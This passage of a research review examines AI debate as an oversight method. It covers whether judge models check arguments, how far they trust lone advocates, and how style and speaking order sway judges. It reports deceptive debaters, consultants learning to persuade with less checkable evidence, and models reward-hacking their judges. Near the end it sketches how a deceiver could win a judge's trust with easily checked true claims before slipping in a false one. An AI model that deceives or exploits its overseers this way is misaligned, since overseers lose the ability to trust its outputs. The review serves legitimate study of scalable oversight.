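The closest debate experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, varied the judge instead, giving judge models personas such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The debaters tended to choose positions that suited the persona over their prior positions. If debaters adjust to the judge they expect, a judge's suspicion would affect what they say as well as how the judge reads it.

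A good test would therefore need to begin with fixed transcripts. Honest and deceptive debaters will sometimes write the same sentence, such as "I ran 1,000 tests and none failed", and the experimenters could count how often it is false for each kind of debater. They could then show judges the same transcript with a clean record, a bad record or no record, giving the true frequencies as Harris and colleagues did in their last experiment. The judge should be able to check some of the claims. With the figures at the start of this section, a judge who discounts correctly would move by 28 points on the report and not at all on the tests it has rerun.

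The test wouldn't be expensive with AI judges. If reading that the honest debater had a bad record cut the judges' accuracy from 60% to 50%, about 400 verdicts in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop. A later test could use live debates in which the debaters know what the judge has read about them.

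## Whether judges check arguments or take them on trust

Judges can safely ignore who made an argument if they check it, but otherwise they rely on the debater's word, knowingly or not, so the debater's honesty matters a great deal. The case for ignoring the source therefore depends partly on how often judges check. The most direct evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues, who examined how each judge reached its verdict as well as whether the verdict was right.

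### Five pairs of models

In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, a model answers a programming problem or an abstract logic puzzle and defends its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. Consultancy leaves out the critic. In both setups, the judge sees the whole problem and the whole answer, so it has everything it needs to check the answer. A computer can mark answers to the 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles they used, so they could also check the judges' verdicts.

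They scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge that approves everything can look accurate when most answers are right. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", precision is how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it, and recall is how many of the answers that deserve the verdict receive it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

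| Debater, then judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Right verdicts the judge had checked, consultancy | Right verdicts the judge had checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
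| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the bottom two rows are too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. Elasky and colleagues counted a verdict as checked if the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. Restating a debater's claim didn't count.

Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. Opus 4.5 approved about 70% of wrong answers after a consultancy and 47% after a debate. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

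### What the judges did with an objection

One programming problem gives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, approved the program after rerunning the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, all of which passed. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge worked out the minimum again and traced the program on a request for three nodes and a total of 3. The program accepted the request even though the minimum for three nodes is 5, so the judge changed its verdict.

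In another problem, the proposed program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out this case, though it misreported the output as 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of checks. In the row for 0, it described a special rule that makes the program print 1, but the program has no such rule. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, although tracing three lines of code would have exposed the error.

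Elasky and colleagues say that judges like this one treat the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. That fits the verification rates, but in this transcript the judge settled the dispute with a fact it had made up instead of taking the critic's word. A judge that doesn't check can go wrong even when it distrusts the debater it should distrust.

The judges that stopped checking also did no worse overall. The checking rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 82% to 31% once a critic joined, but its score hardly changed. In both of the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so going along with it did not hurt the judge's score. That is reassuring only because these critics had no reason to mislead, since the rules let a critic agree with the proposer and both could win. A critic with an aim of its own could do far more damage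 to a judge that checks so rarely.

Even these critics sometimes invented faults. In the programming debates, between 3% and 11% of all the critics' decisions were objections to correct programs. One critic traced a correct program but left out the step that updates a counter, so it got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that took objections on trust would have accepted this one.

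The evidence comes from only five pairs, and the three successful ones were also the most capable. Critics lacked an advantage in the same pairs where judges failed to check, so we can't tell whether more checking alone would have helped. Claude Opus estimated the verification rates from samples of transcripts, no human checked its readings, and each rate could be off by 10 points or more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, recommends that anyone planning to use debate first test whether the critic beats the judge working alone on a small set of questions with known answers, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

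### Telling a judge to be suspicious

The original instructions told judges to treat a proposer's defence of its own code as biased, trace an example themselves, require a specific failing input before calling a program wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed all four instructions and ran the Qwen3.5-35B judge again. Its score after consultancy rose from 69 to 77, while its score after debate rose only from 83 to 85. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 7.

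The sceptical instructions made the judge reject many more right answers without catching many more wrong ones. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both concluded that a program was correct, and it was. The judge overruled them, wrongly claiming that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevents this.

This warning is about the closest the debate experiments come to an instruction to discount arguments by source. The effect of the instructions depended on the judge. The larger Qwen3.5-122B hardly responded to the change in wording. With gpt-oss-20B, removing the instructions lowered the scores, partly because the judge began giving verdicts in a format the software couldn't read. The warning also applied to every proposer, whatever its record, and came with three other instructions, so its separate effect is unknown. Still, a weak judge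 told to be suspicious may find faults that aren't there, whereas the simulated customers in the refund experiment responded to low trust by looking up the shop's policy.

### How far judges trust a lone advocate

Consultancy offers a simple measure of a judge's trust. If the consultant defends the right answer half the time, a perfect judge will side with it half the time. A judge that sides with it more often must be accepting some wrong answers. If *a* is the share of cases in which the judge agrees with the consultant, and *a* is at least 50%, then

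highest possible accuracy = 150% − *a*

because the judge can at best accept every right answer and spend all its rejections on wrong ones.

Early AI judges trusted consultants far too much. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies between language models. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan's AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At that rate, its accuracy couldn't exceed 60%. Julian Michael, who worked with Arnesen, called this judge "way too exploitable" in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Its trust in consultants made debate look better by comparison.

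An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with Arnesen and colleagues' consultant 72% of the time, even before they trained the consultant to persuade. They therefore built a less trusting judge by training the model further on verdicts that people had given in earlier debates and consultancies. This judge agreed with the untrained consultant only 36% of the time, and with the fully trained one about 50% of the time. It was still more accurate when judging debates (77%) than when judging a single consultant (68%).

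Rebuttal seems to have had little effect on the judge's accuracy. The judge was 75% accurate when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, did as well as two-round ones. The judge mainly needed to see the evidence on both sides. Debate training also gave it more evidence, as debaters ended up quoting nearly twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Consultants ended up quoting 70% fewer, although this fall varied so much that it was barely significant. Since the software verified these quotations, the consultants were apparently learning to persuade with less that the judge could rely on.

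These judges are now two years old, but a lone advocate still sways newer ones. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected right answers in 21% of all cases and approved wrong ones in 16%. After it heard the proposer defend the answer, those figures were 2.5% and 28%. Its overall error rate fell because the proposer was right more often than not, which might not be true of a known deceiver.

People are also easily swayed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge specific claims about the disease, such as that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In consultancy, a GPT-4o adviser defended an assigned answer, cited sources and took questions. In debate, two GPT-4o advisers took opposite sides.

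By the figures Rahman and colleagues give for 448 consultancies, people ended up on the consultant's side about 73% of the time, much like the ordinary GPT-4-Turbo. They were more likely to change their answer when the consultant correctly contradicted them (75%) than when it wrongly did so (51%). Among people with mainstream views, the rate for wrong contradictions was 60%.

### Debate with human and AI judges

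Debate protected the same people fairly well. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a consultant. People with mainstream views did 15 points better with debate than with consultancy, and they moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Sceptics did about 5 points better with debate, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also gave AI judges invented personal profiles and beliefs to match these groups. Those judges reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without a profile.

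Carro and colleagues found that human judges gained 16 points from debate, but results for AI judges were mixed. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, a drop too large to be chance. They conclude that debate may be a good way for people to oversee AI but that its benefits for weaker AI judges are doubtful.

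Part of the contrast between human and AI judges comes from where they started. About half of the people began with a false belief, so they had more to correct than most of the larger AI judges, which already knew more than 80% of the answers. A fairer comparison uses the AI judges that Carro and colleagues instructed to hold a belief, which was false in half of the cases. Those judges started at about 50%. GPT-4o then gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. The AI judges still did worse than people, though a false belief they were instructed to hold may be harder to correct with evidence than an ordinary mistake.

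Some of the human judges seemed to know when they had learned enough from a debate to judge it. Across the debates and group sessions, people were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An organiser who acted only on verdicts with confidence of at least 85 would keep 28% of all verdicts.

Extra judges may help a little if they vote independently. Groups of people who decided by majority vote were right 43% of the time before a debate and 63% after it, a slightly bigger gain than individuals made. Letting groups discuss the debate added nothing. AI judges that talked to one another often gave in to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach agreement, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. So members of a panel, like a single judge, can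 accept someone else's conclusion instead of checking the debate.

The debaters in these two studies had not trained on the judges' verdicts, so a judge that does well against them may do worse against debaters that have. In the mathematics training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy eventually collapsed when the judge saw only the solution, because the model learned to exploit the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps, then levelled off below what the model reached when an answer key set the reward.

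### Style and speaking order

A judge who doesn't check an argument may go by how it sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of them guilty, and the rules forbade them to invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions were padded with extra words, some used needless jargon, some relied on logical fallacies, and some repeated an early claim so that readers would fix on it. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect.

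Each of 369 people read one of 68 debates. Rewriting one side's speech raised the chance that a reader would pick that side by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 14. Each of the four rewriting styles seemed to help by 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to confirm the effect of any single style. The researchers had kept only the rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so a typical wordy or jargon-filled speech may have less effect.

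The 88 readers who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, about what we would expect if the style had no effect. Everyone else chose it 63% of the time. The readers who spotted the manipulation may have discounted that side's arguments. But the question about bias came after the verdict, so some may have named whichever side they had already rejected. Either way, only about 30% of readers identified the right side.

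Liu and colleagues also weakened debate's own defence by rewriting one side's speeches and leaving the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never got to point out the fallacy or the jargon. In his talk, Michael said that debate has to rely on the opponent to expose manipulation. He also suggested that judges could accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith, under rules that the opponent helps to enforce. This would discount sources based on their conduct within the debate. Nobody has tested whether it would have protected the readers of the detective stories.

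Readers who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's motive. Looking at physical evidence may lead people to the culprit, or more careful readers may both look at it and find the culprit. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether pointing judges towards such evidence improves accuracy.

Speaking order had a larger effect than style. Readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Averaged over the two orders, they did barely better than a coin toss. (The stories were hard. The researchers had chosen as the innocent suspect the one whom earlier readers most often blamed.)

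AI judges have shown the opposite preference. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* compared debates in which both sides spoke at once with debates in which the second speaker could see and answer the first. The questions were matters of opinion, such as moral dilemmas, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of six match-ups between models. The researchers suggest that the second speaker benefits from an extra chance to attack and from having the last word. The second speaker in the detective debates also had the last word but didn't benefit from it, so an organiser can't correct for speaking order by giving one side a fixed handicap. Having both sides speak at once avoids the problem, and so does showing the judge each debate in both orders.

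In the same experiments, sincere arguments were more persuasive, but insincere ones earned higher ratings. GPT-5 rated the arguments without knowing who had written them or why, and it found that the insincere ones were clearer and more relevant and cited more evidence. The debate judge may have been responding to its own opinions rather than to the quality of the arguments. It gave the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and whichever side each defended. If the judge shares the debaters' opinions, sincere debaters will look persuasive because the judge already agreed with them.

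### When a little checking does harm

A small experiment with older models suggests that a judge who can check some claims won't necessarily do better than one who can check none. A researcher invented three continents, wrote a page of facts about the politics and history of each, and wrote 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, one defending the right answer and one a wrong answer. Both had the page of facts. The judge didn't, but it could ask another model that had the page, a limited number of times, whether the text supported a particular claim. The table shows how often the wrong side won.

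| Questions allowed | Judge as large as the debaters (70B) | Much smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the 20-question figure, which comes from 39. Some of the smaller judge's changes could be due to chance, but the larger judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one question as with none.

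The larger judge went wrong mostly because it got a misleading answer about a true claim. In one debate it asked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute. The model with the facts answered no, and the judge held this against the honest debater. The smaller judge usually went wrong by confirming a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusting the rest of that debater's case.

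A known deceiver could exploit this second mistake by making a few true claims that are easy to check, letting the judge confirm them, and then relying on the judge's trust to get a false claim accepted once the judge has no questions left to test it. A judge with few checks should therefore use them on the claims that would change the verdict if they were false, and shouldn't let a debater choose which claims to test.

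The top row is also evidence against the idea that a judge always has to check facts. With no questions, the larger judge was right 98% of the time about places it had never heard of, just from comparing the two cases. The dishonest debaters were evidently not very good. The honest debater could cite real events and figures, and the dishonest one mostly had to explain them away. These debates can't show how well a judge would do against a stronger model trained to deceive, because the dishonest side was only prompted to defend a wrong answer.
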